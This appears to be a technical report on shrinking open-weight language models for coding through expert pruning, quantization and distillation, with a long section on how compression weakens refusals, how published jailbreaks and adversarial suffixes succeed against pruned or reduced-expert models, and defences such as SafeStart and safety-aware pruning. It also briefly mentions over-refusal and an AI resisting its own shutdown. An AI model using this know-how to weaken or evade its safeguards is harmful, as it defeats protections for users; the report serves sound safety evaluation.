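A model pruned at random performs badly if it is used without retraining. Jha's randomly halved models could barely program, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.377 on translation with a random half of its experts, compared with 0.864 with a well-chosen half. But Michaud and colleagues found that a small Llama model reached the same loss on Python after thousands of steps of retraining, whether the parts to remove were chosen at random or by an informed method.

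The two findings are compatible. Without retraining, the remaining parts stay as they were, so deleting one that many others depend on can break the whole model. Retraining adjusts the remaining parts to work without it. With enough retraining, the number of weights left matters more than which ones they are.

A short run of further training is not enough to restore what pruning removed. Salim and colleagues removed 10% of a Llama model, using either maths problems or books as the calibration text. The model solved 70.8% of the maths test when calibrated on maths problems and 18.7% when calibrated on books. After further training on 1.5 million tokens of maths problems, the scores were 68.8% and 15.6%, so the training did not make up for calibrating on books. The learning rate was one twentieth of the one Dhoka and colleagues used for full training, and a higher rate might have worked better.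 But in Kim and colleagues' study, the choice of experts still mattered after 300 million tokens of training.

With far more training, even very poor performance right after pruning can stop mattering. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a pruned model that was close to useless at first, with a perplexity of 24,686 on web text. After 50 billion tokens of retraining, over 30,000 times as many as Salim and colleagues used, it was comparable to models pruned in other ways. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) likewise reports almost no correlation between a pruned network's performance before and after retraining.

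Less training may be enough when pruning removes only scattered weights. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) finds that adjusting the remaining weights closes most of the gap between simple and sophisticated pruning scores, especially in larger models. However, even the simplest score in that comparison keeps the largest weights rather than choosing at random. One possible explanation for such results is that many parameters are interchangeable. *DRPruning* (2024) found evidence for this when repeated runs of one method removed different parts but reached similar perplexity.

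Most of the evidence that the choice of experts stops mattering after further training comes from loss, perplexity and general accuracy tests, which are weak measures of coding ability. None of these studies retrained a randomly pruned MoE model and then ran the programs it wrote. A developer with one machine and a few hours for training should still choose carefully which experts to keep.

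## Do distillation, narrow training or quantization work better?

Quantization is usually the better first step for someone who has a good open-weight model but too little memory to run it. Jha compared pruning and quantization at similar file sizes and found that the full model coded at least as well as the pruned one whenever it could fit at three or more bits per weight. Pruning becomes competitive only below three bits. Distillation and training from scratch can produce much smaller models, but they require far more data and computing.

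| Route | Memory | Data | Training | Breadth that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert pruning | Falls with the share of experts deleted | A few million tokens of sample text | None, or a few hours of recovery | Much less outside the calibration subjects |
| Quantization | Falls with the bits per weight | A small sample text | None | Probably most of it, at three bits or more |
| Distillation into a smaller model | Depends on the student's size | Hundreds of millions of tokens to over 100 billion | Hours to days on data-centre GPUs | Depends on the student's size and training text |
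| Training from scratch on code | Depends on the design | Usually the most | Usually the most | Whatever the code and its comments contain |

### Training a small model on code alone

The most direct way to get a narrow model is to train a small one only on code. This might fail if a model learns hard skills by combining simpler ones, because narrow data may leave out the simpler ones. Michaud and colleagues showed that this can happen in a larger version of their parity task.

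Each input now had 64 task bits. In each of four simple problems, the network had to give the parity of a different set of four bits, and in the combined problem it had to give the parity of all 16 bits from those sets. The 16-bit problem is very hard to learn directly because finding only some of the bits doesn't improve the network's answers. Even a network that has found 15 of the 16 is right only half the time, since the missing bit flips the answer at random. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four.

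The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple problems and the 16-bit one. Of these, 27 learned the 16-bit problem within two billion examples, and most of them needed fewer than 200 million. The researchers also trained 40 networks on the 16-bit problem alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though only one in five examples in the mixture came from that problem.

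Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network trained on the mixture computes the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combines them in its second. Networks with two hidden layers did learn much faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned the 16-bit problem from the mixture, so this can't be the whole explanation.

They call the parity task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. Narrow training works in many domains. Self-driving systems, for example, don't need to be trained on a library of text first. The effect is probably much weaker for code than for parity, because a model that has half learned Python already predicts many tokens correctly and can improve from there.

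Evidence from real code is mostly indirect, partly because few coding models are that narrow. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes the training data of several coding models. SantaCoder's was almost entirely Python, Java and JavaScript files, so its only English was in comments and names. StarCoder's developers added bug reports, descriptions of code changes and notebooks, and Qwen2.5-Coder's developers added prose about code.

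Whether natural language in the training text helps seems to depend on the task. *Comparing the Pre-trained Models of Source Code by Re-pre-training* (2026) retrained older code models under one set-up. Including natural language made results worse on one type of coding task but was important for summarizing code in words. Surprisingly, the best model of one architecture at writing code from an English description had no natural language in its training text.

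A model trained mostly on code may also be poor at following instructions. According to *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026), code-focused models start out poor at natural language, and further training on prose about software improves them. The study didn't test whether this training made them worse at coding.

Training on more than one programming language also seems to help. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compared training twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one language with training once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of another language. For most languages with little training text, adding the second language improved results significantly. Some of that gain may come from training on new text instead of repeating the same text.

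Narrow training is less risky when it comes after broad training. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned 14 base models on code, on prose or on an equal mixture. On each code-generation test, either code alone or the mixture gave the best result. But these models had already been trained on broad text, and fine-tuning doesn't make a model smaller. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) estimates that mixing also helps natural-language reasoning, which is best when 15% to 25% of the training text is code.

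A developer who trains from scratch would therefore probably want English and several programming languages in the data, so the model would not be purely for coding. The amount of training needed is a bigger obstacle. Each run in the two-language comparison used about 40,000 times as much text as Jha used to calibrate his pruning.

### Learning from a larger model's probabilities

A model learns more from each token in distillation than in ordinary training, which uses only the token that came next in the text. Distillation trains the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, so it can learn that "yield" would have been reasonable where the text had "return".

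Developers often soften these probabilities so that the unlikely tokens count for more. If the teacher gives token v a raw score z(v), its softened probability is

p(v) = exp( z(v)/T ) / Σ exp( z(u)/T ), summed over all tokens u

where T is called the temperature. With three candidates that score 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The student's scores go through the same formula to give q(v). Training then minimizes Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ), the measure that Hyeon and Do used to retrain a pruned model's router, averaged over the text. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A developer who can only see a closed model's answers can still train a student on the text, but each token then carries less information.

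Michaud and colleagues compared three ways to make a small model that predicts Python files:

- They trained models of nine sizes from random starting weights on Python alone.
- They trained models of the same nine sizes, also from random weights, to imitate Llama-3.1-8B on Python with a temperature of 2.
- They pruned Llama-3.2-1B to various sizes and gave it recovery training on Python.

For a given model size and amount of Python text, the pruned models reached a much lower loss than the other two kinds. The same researchers found a similar pattern in small networks that recognize handwritten even digits. Pruning a larger network to a given size took less data to reach 97% accuracy than distillation or training from scratch did at that size. Only pruning reliably reached that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

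They call the language-model result tentative. They didn't adjust the training settings to each model's size, they measured loss without running any programs, and they tested nothing outside Python. The models were also tiny by current standards.

The fixed data budget also favours pruning because it counts only the Python text. The pruned models started with what Llama-3.2-1B had already learned, while the distilled students were trained from scratch. Meta had made Llama-3.2-1B itself by pruning a larger Llama model and using distillation to train the pruned model. The experiment is good evidence that reusing a trained model takes less training than starting again, but weaker evidence that distillation is a poor way to train.

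### Distilling into a pruned model

Developers can also combine pruning with distillation, as NVIDIA does in a method called Minitron. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes using it to shrink a model from 12 billion parameters to 9 billion by removing layers, neurons and some of the numbers that represent each token. The smaller model can process 128,000 tokens on a single GPU with 22 GiB of memory.

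Kim and colleagues made a more drastic cut, from an MoE model with 30 billion parameters to a dense one with 3.3 billion. They converted Qwen3-30B-A3B as follows:

1. Choose eight of the 128 experts in each layer.
2. Join the eight experts' matrices into one feed-forward network, which processes every token. Each expert has 768 neurons, so the new network has 6,144.
3. Delete the router and multiply each expert's output by 1/8, since nothing is left to weight them token by token.
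4. Distil from the original MoE model on general web text.

Before distillation, the converted model was useless, with a perplexity above 5,000 on Wikipedia text. The table compares the distilled model with other students of about the same size, using average accuracy on five language and knowledge tests.

| Starting point | After 0.3 billion tokens | After about 4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Eight experts per layer from the MoE model | 43.4 | 58.1 |
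| Dense 32-billion model, pruned in stages | 40.2 | not tested |
| Dense 32-billion model, pruned in one step | 33.3 | 51.8 |
| The MoE model's attention, with random feed-forward weights | 32.7 | 45.4 |
| Random weights throughout | 30.2 | not tested |

Starting from the experts worked best, but the 6.3-point lead in the last column probably overstates the advantage, because the dense model trained for 4 billion tokens was pruned in a single step. In the shorter runs, pruning the dense model in stages reduced the lead from 10.1 points to 3.2.

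The result also looks weak next to an ordinary small model. Qwen3-1.7B is about half the size and scored 66.6 on the same tests, though Alibaba trained it on far more text. When the converted model had to write out its reasoning on 567 exam questions, 54.5% of its answers were incoherent or repetitive, partly because it had not been trained to follow instructions.

Kim and colleagues measured coding only by how well the student predicted correct solutions. Their student was slightly worse than the student pruned from the dense model on HumanEval and clearly better on MBPP. Nobody knows how well a version distilled on code would do.

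The conversion reduces the memory needed for the weights from 56.9 GiB to 6.2 GiB. Speed improves less for a single user, from 217 to 279 tokens per second with a short prompt, because the MoE model already used only about 3 billion parameters per token. At the reported pace, the longer distillation would take about two days on two data-centre GPUs.

### What a small student forgets

A small student model may have to give up breadth to become good at one thing. In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023), Fu, Peng and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's worked maths answers. The small models became better at maths but worse at other tasks.

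Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) separate the effect of narrow training from the effect of size in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*. They used Qwen3-32B, a dense model, as the teacher and trained pruned versions of it to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event. They scored the models on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every type of event equal weight.

Narrow training by itself did little harm. Training the unpruned model on its own headline answers lowered its MMLU score only from 83.6% to about 82%. Removing half of the weights cut the score to 40.3% before any distillation. The smallest students, with 16% of the weights, scored at most 26.9%, close to guessing. The best of these students still scored 0.776 on headlines, compared with 0.847 for the unpruned model trained the same way.

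So distillation can produce a specialist that does its own task fairly well after losing nearly everything the exam measures. But choosing one of 35 labels is much easier than writing a program, so a coding student would probably have to be much larger. And the headline score measures agreement with the teacher, because the teacher supplied the answers that were counted as correct.

When the training text included the teacher's reasoning, distillation restored some of the general knowledge that the half-size students had lost to pruning, even though all of the reasoning was about headlines. Half-size students with fully trainable layers lost further general knowledge when they trained on labels alone. At 16% of the original size, students had no general knowledge left, whichever format the researchers used.

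Pruning in stages improved performance on the task but not breadth. Pruning straight to 16% and distilling once gave a headline score of 0.713, while four rounds of pruning and distilling gave 0.776. The number of rounds hardly changed the exam score.

### Pruning or quantization at the same size

Quantization keeps every expert and every neuron, so it doesn't require giving up one subject to keep another. In a simple version, the software divides the weights into blocks and rounds each weight to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, where b is the number of bits per weight. If the weights in a block run from −1 to 1, rounding changes a weight by at most 0.07 with four bits, 0.14 with three and 0.33 with two. Better versions use sample text to find the weights that matter most and round those more accurately.

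Jha applied such formats to the full Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and to the version with half its experts deleted. The table lists the resulting models by file size, with the percentage of problems each solved on the first attempt.

| Model | Size | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts, 4 bits | 11.4 GB | 90.2 | 72.0 |
| Full model, 2 bits (IQ2_M) | 13.0 GB | 89.6 | 73.0 |
| Half the experts, 5 bits | 13.3 GB | 91.5 | 74.9 |
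| Full model, 2 bits (Q2_K) | 13.5 GB | 84.8 | 75.4 |
| Full model, 3 bits | 17.1 GB | 89.0 | 77.5 |
| Half the experts, 8 bits | 19.75 GB | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| Full model, 4 bits | 22.3 GB | 88.4 | 75.9 |

At eight bits, the full model takes 38 GB and scores 89.0 and 77.2. The three-bit version takes less than half as much memory with no measurable loss on these tests. It also beats the eight-bit pruned model by 4.8 points on MBPP+ (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 7.7), despite being 2.6 GB smaller.

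At around 13 GB, the result depends on which two-bit format the pruned model is compared with. The five-bit pruned model beat the Q2_K version on HumanEval+ by 6.7 points (confidence interval 3.0 to 11.0). It led the IQ2_M version by 1.9 points on each benchmark, which is within the margin of error. The bit counts in the names are approximate, since 13 GB over 36 billion weights is nearly three bits per weight.

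Jha advises quantizing to three bits first and pruning only if the model still doesn't fit. The advice about three bits is well supported for this model. His claim that pruning works better below that size relies on a comparison with Q2_K, but a developer could use IQ2_M instead. The 11.4 GB pruned model is a better argument for pruning, because it scored about the same as IQ2_M and leaves another 1.6 GB free for a longer conversation.

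These tests covered only coding. The pruned model's perplexity on conversation had more than doubled before any quantization below eight bits, while the full model has all its experts. Rounding the full model to two bits might also damage its general ability, but if the two models code equally well, the full one is probably the better choice for anyone who sometimes asks about other things.

Quantization can also make a model faster, unlike deleting experts. The pruned model generated 61 tokens per second at eight bits and 85 at four, because at four bits the machine moved less data for each token.

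Deeper pruning compares worse with quantization. With a more carefully chosen quarter of the experts, Jha's pruned model scored at most 82.9 on HumanEval+, well below the full model's 89.6 at two bits. With three eighths of the experts and better calibration text, it scored 83.5 and took more memory than the two-bit model.

### A second attempt hides some of the damage

Single-attempt tests may exaggerate the harm that compression does in practice. On the first attempt, the 13 GB two-bit model was about three points behind the eight-bit model on the two benchmarks combined. Jha then gave each model one chance to repair its failed programs using test feedback, which brought the two-bit model to 86.0% of the problems solved and the eight-bit model to 85.8%.

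Even after the repair attempt, the heavily pruned model, with a quarter of its experts, scored 6.5 points below the two-bit one. That result doesn't settle which approach is better at 13 GB, where the scores were closer and the pruned model had half its experts and five bits per weight.

A second attempt would help a quantized model because rounding can make it choose a wrong token in a program it could otherwise write correctly, and the test result helps locate the error. But real projects rarely provide such exact feedback.

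### Using all three methods together

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model that NVIDIA made for machines with 24 GB of memory by combining pruning, distillation and quantization. NVIDIA started with an MoE model of 120 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer. It ranked the experts with REAP, then ran a search to decide how many to keep in each layer and how wide to make them. The search balanced agreement with the original model against a target size. The resulting model has between 240 and 496 experts in each layer and 74 billion parameters in total.

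The search and the distillation that followed used 120 billion tokens and took about 64 hours on 128 GPUs. The average score on nine benchmarks fell from 57.6 to 54.7, before further training and quantization. The resulting model is a general one, not a coding specialist, because the calibration and training text covered many subjects.

NVIDIA then stored the experts at just over two bits per weight, which shrank the model from 148 GB to 22.1 GB. Rounding this coarse does a lot of damage, so the company trained the model to work with the rounded weights, over a schedule of about 25 billion tokens. The original 16-bit version served as a teacher, but with a different loss:

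L = 1 − Σ min( p(v), q(v) ) / Σ max( p(v), q(v) )

NVIDIA found that a loss based on the overlap between the teacher's and student's probabilities worked better at two bits than the usual distillation loss. To compute it, the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token are added up, divided by the sum of the larger ones, and subtracted from 1. If the teacher gives "return" a probability of 0.9 and "print" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5, the loss is 1 − 0.6/1.4 = 0.57. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.18.

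NVIDIA also reports that a larger network at fewer bits is more accurate for its size than a smaller network at more bits. That seems to conflict with the results around 13 GB, where Jha's pruned model at five bits did at least as well on HumanEval+ as the full model at two bits. Training is a likely reason for the difference, because Jha did not train his models after quantizing them. NVIDIA still had to prune, since the 120-billion-parameter original would have taken about 36 GB at the same average precision.

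A programmer at home can't repeat this process, because the pruning and distillation alone took over 8,000 GPU-hours. But NVIDIA has published the finished model, so many users may not need to compress one themselves.

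## Does a pruned model keep its safety behaviour?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model pruned for coding still refuses harmful requests. Studies of these models mostly test whether the programs they write work. The evidence about refusals comes from models compressed in other ways, where heavy pruning has usually weakened refusals and light pruning has sometimes strengthened them.

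Safety behaviour includes at least four things, and pruning can change one of them without changing the others:

- The model refuses harmful requests, such as a request for working ransomware. The share it declines is its refusal rate.
- It answers harmless requests, even ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Declining these is over-refusal.
- It tells the truth, which pruned models can fail to do in perfectly fluent prose.
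- It keeps to its instructions when it works as an agent, for example by editing only the files the user named.

Most measurements cover refusals, a few also cover over-refusal, and very few cover agents. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes using REAP to remove 30% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, calibrating once on REAP's standard mixture of text and once on general web text. The two versions scored 79.7% and 77.1% on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, but 71.3% and 28.1% on HumanEval, a coding test. Instruction following seems to depend much less on the calibration text than coding does. But IFEval checks things like length and format, so a model could do well on it and still delete a file that the user told it to leave alone.

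### Why calibrating on code might weaken refusals

Methods such as REAP score each expert only by what it does on the calibration text, and coding text contains few harmful requests. If some experts matter mainly when the model refuses such requests, they may score low, and pruning would then remove them. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which refusals depended on a small share of a model's parts, so losing a few experts could greatly affect refusals.

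When Rasymas and Kvedaras pruned models using English text, a small number of wrong deletions badly damaged the models' Lithuanian. Pruning with coding calibration data might similarly weaken refusals, but this is a hypothesis, because refusals may be less exposed than Lithuanian. They are usually short passages of ordinary English, which coding calibration sets also contain.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025) came closest to testing this in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of two dense chat models. One calibration set contained harmful requests and Llama-2's refusals, and the other contained ordinary instructions, none of them about safety. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests, both plain and with an adversarial suffix, a string of text designed to make a model comply. The table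 gives the percentage of requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model and request | Original | Calibrated on refusals | Calibrated without safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama-2-7B, with suffix | 9 | 13 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B, with suffix | 1 | 4 | 13 |

The calibration text made little difference on plain requests. Under attack, the models calibrated without safety text failed to refuse about two to three times as often as those calibrated on refusals. This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of calibrating on refusals, because the harmful requests in that calibration set came from the same collection as the test. Neither calibration set was code, and Wanda removes scattered weights instead of whole experts.

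Szentmiklossy (2026) studied expert compression in *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, using Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. According to the abstract, the effects on fairness and safety depend heavily on the proportion of safety data, and merging experts with HC-SMoE was the least stable method. The abstract also reports that some heavily pruned models looked steadier on fairness benchmarks even though their answers had drifted further from the original model's. It gives no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear.

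### Refusals after removing layers

Refusals also fell in a study whose calibration text included safety examples, so calibration can't be the whole explanation. Dhoka and colleagues removed whole layers from four small dense models, and took a sixth of their calibration examples from a set of harmful and harmless prompts. The unpruned models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones refused 29% to 51%.

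A model that doesn't refuse may still give no useful help. Dhoka and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained one of 27 phrases, and they didn't judge whether the other answers were harmful. Some were probably nonsense, since the same models had lost nearly all of their ability to do maths and call functions. The refusal count seems sound, because one of the researchers labelled 240 answers without knowing which model had written them, and 92% of those labels matched the automatic ones.

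Recovery training makes the loss more serious, because it can restore a model's abilities without restoring its refusals. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after one million tokens of recovery training. The last column is the average of the percentage of harmful requests refused and the percentage of harmless requests answered.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average |
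|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| Retrained without safety data | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Retrained on an equal mixture | about 99% | 59% | 70% |

The version retrained without safety data regained 58% of the original's function-calling score and 77% of its score for valid JSON. It could use tools again, but it refused only half of the harmful requests. It also improved on the original by declining far fewer harmless requests, half of which the original had declined. Neither change is visible in the average, because the lost refusals and the reduced over-refusal cancel out almost exactly.

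The equal mixture included safety prompts. Its refusal rate for harmful requests is an estimate from the other two columns. The retrained model copied the original's refusals of harmful requests, but it also copied its tendency to refuse harmless ones. Training four times as long lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests only to 52%.

Dhoka and colleagues also tried giving each ability a share of the training in proportion to how badly pruning had damaged it. With this mixture, Qwen refused 9% of harmless requests and, judging from its average score, about 68% of harmful ones. For most users that would be a better balance than either version in the table, but Qwen still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests.

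SmolLM2 showed a similar trade-off. After training on the equal mixture, it refused 75% of harmful requests and 21% of harmless ones. The rates were lower, at 43% and 8%, after training on a mixture designed to restore its total score across all abilities, though that mixture was not intended to weaken refusals.

### Refusals when fewer experts are active

Potraghloo and colleagues tested MoE models that keep all their experts but use fewer of them on each token, which operators do to generate text faster. They had each model use about two thirds of the experts its router would normally pick, and sent it 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside a published jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer, with all the usual experts and then with fewer.

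| Model | Experts per token | Plain request | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | 7.6 → 7.6 | 46.6 → 65.0 |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | 3.4 → 2.8 | 24.2 → 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | 12.3 → 15.7 | 43.6 → 50.2 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | 8.7 → 9.5 | 41.7 → 42.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 6.6 → 6.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 10.0 → 5.8 |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | 37.3 → 32.4 | 86.9 → 81.6 |

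The first three models answered significantly more harmful requests under the jailbreak, while Qwen3 and Moonlight answered fewer. Two other models got worse only when the researchers removed more experts. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points at this setting, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. An operator who tested only requests without the jailbreak would also have missed most of it.

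The automatic judge somewhat overstated the rise in harmful answers because it counted many partial answers as harmful. Two people who labelled the answers found a rise of 13.6 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with the judge's 18.4. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rise they found was 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

These results don't transfer directly to expert pruning, because a pruned model usually still runs the full number of experts per token. Part of the harm in this study also came from weaker layer output, which pruning may avoid. The three affected models don't rescale the gate values of the chosen experts to a fixed total, so using fewer experts weakens the layer's output. Weakening the output this way raised harmful compliance in all three, even with no experts removed. Removing experts but restoring the lost strength raised compliance only on Qwen1.5-MoE. Pruning an expert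 by deleting its row from the router raises the gate values of the remaining experts.

Most of the change happened at the start of an answer. Of the 101 requests that Qwen1.5-MoE answered harmfully only with fewer experts, 92 led to a different first token. A model tends to continue as it began, refusing after "I can't" and helping after "Sure". Potraghloo and colleagues therefore designed SafeStart, which runs the usual number of experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then fewer after that. Under the same jailbreak, it brought the three affected models to within 1.3 points of their original rates and kept at least 85% of the speed gain at small and moderate batch sizes.

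SafeStart gives less protection when a jailbreak dictates the opening words or hides the harmful task further on. It also can't help a model whose experts have been deleted, because it works by running the full set on the opening. A developer who prunes experts has to choose deletions that preserve refusals, or restore refusals by training.

### When pruning makes a model refuse more

Light pruning can increase refusals. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to prune the attention layers of three 7-billion-parameter chat models, without further training. They tested the models on 225 malicious tasks, each placed in ten jailbreak prompts. When they removed 20% of the attention weights from Llama-2 Chat, its refusals rose by an average of 8.5% across five types of task. With 30% removed, it refused less often than at 20% and was less safe than the original model.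 Vicuna also refused more after moderate pruning, while Mistral barely changed.

Hasan and colleagues counted any attempt at a malicious task as a failure to refuse, even if the answer was wrong or irrelevant, so the increase in refusals isn't simply due to the pruned model being too damaged to give harmful answers. They suggest that pruning makes the model less distracted by the story around the request. That may be right, but the benefit was small on a more familiar set of 5,720 harmful requests, where Llama-2 refused 5,699 before pruning and 5,706 with 20% of its attention weights removed.

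The cut was also much smaller than halving a model's experts. Attention accounts for about a third of the weights in Llama-2's layers, so removing 20% of the attention weights removes roughly 7% of the model. Llama-2 had already been through extensive safety training. Mistral had much less, and general pruning can't strengthen refusal behaviour that a model barely has.

Pruning aimed at safety had a much larger effect on the same version of Mistral. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of its weights, choosing those that mattered far more to its unsafe answers than to its safe ones. The model's refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and the share of unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.2%. Four kinds of automated jailbreak succeeded 46% to 54% of the time before pruning and 0.7% to 22% of the time afterwards.

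The pruned Mistral also refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its score for general helpfulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Si and colleagues call this a balanced result, and it is better than some alternatives. One rival method in their comparison produced no unsafe answers but refused every harmless request. Still, a coding assistant that refuses nearly half of the harmless requests on such a test would frustrate people who work on security. Over-refusal rose less in two larger Mistral models, from 17.7% to 25.3% in one and from 16.3% to 24.3% in the other.

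Jha ruined a Qwen model when he used a similar comparison between two kinds of text to pick half of its experts. Si and colleagues avoided this by removing a little of the model at a time and recalculating the scores after each step. When they removed the same 3% evenly in a single pass, the helpfulness score dropped sharply to 2.70.

A pruning method can also protect refusals while pruning for another purpose. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) describes AAPP, which chooses which parts of the model to skip for each batch of prompts. If a prompt looks more like known harmful prompts than harmless ones, AAPP exempts some of the model's channels from pruning. With 30% pruned, one model refused 57% of test prompts with this protection, 38% with the same kind of pruning but no protection, and 32% with random pruning.

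The exact figures are doubtful. The paper attributes them to Llama-2-7B but lists separate results for Llama-2-7B, so one set probably belongs to Qwen2.5-14B. Some of the error rates in the text also differ from those in the paper's own table. Still, all three models that Patel and colleagues tested improved with the protection. AAPP speeds up a model but doesn't shrink it, because every channel has to stay in memory in case a later prompt needs it. Someone pruning a model to fit on a smaller machine would have to decide in advance which parts to protect.

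The studies disagree mainly because they pruned in different ways. Hasan and colleagues removed very little from a model with strong refusals, Si and colleagues chose weights specifically to prevent unsafe answers, and Dhoka and colleagues removed up to a quarter of a model's layers without specifically protecting refusals. A developer who uses coding text to choose which half of the experts to delete is also making a large cut without protecting refusals, so the discouraging results are more relevant.

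### Specialists made in other ways

A specialist model made by distillation learns refusals only if the training material contains them. In a small example of this, Dhoka and colleagues retrained each pruned model on answers written by its unpruned original. Qwen learned to refuse as the original did only when the training data included safety prompts. A student model that starts from random weights has no refusals, so training it only on its teacher's code would probably give it few or none.

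Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even though it removes no part of the model, so Chhabra and Khalili left out quantization methods that involve further training. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a way to restore safety in fine-tuned models while they are running, and tests which training data the method needs. Leaving out maths and code raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0.05% to 0.08%, but leaving out data on following instructions raised it to 4.88%. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.2 points of 61.6% without the instruction data, so the loss of safety again did not show in task scores. The experiment varied the training data for the repair method, not for a specialist model, but it suggests that code alone is a poor source of safe behaviour.

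Quantization seems to weaken refusals less than pruning does. Szentmiklossy found it generally more stable than expert compression, though it still had some effect. In Potraghloo and colleagues' tests, the official four-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer active experts, but its rate of harmful answers under the jailbreak was 8.5 points lower than the full-precision model's. In Si and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B gave about as many unsafe answers at eight bits as it did uncompressed (20.7% against 22.8%). But *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that careless rounding can weaken safety training and increase bias, and proposes storing the most sensitive weights at higher precision.

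Chhabra and Khalili offer an explanation for the difference. They found that pruning often changes where in the network the refusal signal appears, while quantization left it in place in every case they tested. They link this shift to the loss of safety, but their own results fit that poorly. In Llama-3, the signal stayed in place when they calibrated without safety text and moved when they calibrated on refusals, yet the first version was less safe. Whatever the explanation, the risk to refusals is another reason for someone choosing between the two methods to try quantization first.

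### What to check before release

Coding scores don't measure refusals, so refusals need separate tests. These should use the exact version people will download, at its final precision and with the settings they will use. The developer should also run the same prompts on the original model, because many models refuse too little or too much even before pruning.

1. Measure refusals on plain requests and under several published jailbreaks. With 100 prompts and a refusal rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so a few hundred prompts are better. Potraghloo and colleagues' full set of 1,416 requests takes only minutes to run and judge on one graphics card.
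2. Measure over-refusal separately, and don't average it with the refusal rate. For a coding model, the harmless prompts should include ordinary security work, such as finding a weakness in one's own server.
3. Include harmful requests that have nothing to do with code, and some in other languages. Pruning may have affected these differently from requests for malicious programs.
4. Read a sample of the answers. Counting stock phrases misses indirect refusals and treats gibberish as compliance, and automatic judges can mistake a partial answer for a harmful one.
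5. Give the model agent tasks with explicit limits, such as a folder it must not touch or a command it must not run. Check the record of what it did as well as its final message, since a program can pass every test after the model has broken a rule to write it.
6. Check factual claims in documentation and explanations, which running the code won't test.

If the pruned model refuses fewer harmful requests than the original did, the developer can add harmful requests and the original model's refusals to the calibration text and prune again, or use the same material for recovery training. Either way, the new examples should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, with helpful answers. If the original model tends to refuse those too, the developer needs another source for the answers, or the pruned model will learn to over-refuse as Qwen did. Each round of pruning, training or quantization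 can change which requests the model refuses, so the developer has to repeat the tests on the final version.

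## Is a model safer because it can do less?

A model can't help with a task it is unable to do. If pruning for coding really removed a model's knowledge of biology, the model would be little use to someone planning a biological weapon, even if it no longer refused harmful requests.

Michaud and colleagues give several reasons why narrow systems might be safer. Such systems may lack abilities that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers may find it easier to understand how they work and verify what they will do. Acting independently in the world also takes a wide range of skills, so people may be less likely to lose control of a collection of narrow tools. Michaud and colleagues offer these as possibilities but do not test them. Their experiments are about how to make narrow models.

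The point about control comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that many systems, each doing a task of limited scope and duration, could together provide everything people want from advanced AI. A translation system's task, for example, ends with the sentence it is translating, so acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown would not help it do that task. Developers could also test each system separately and use some systems to check others.

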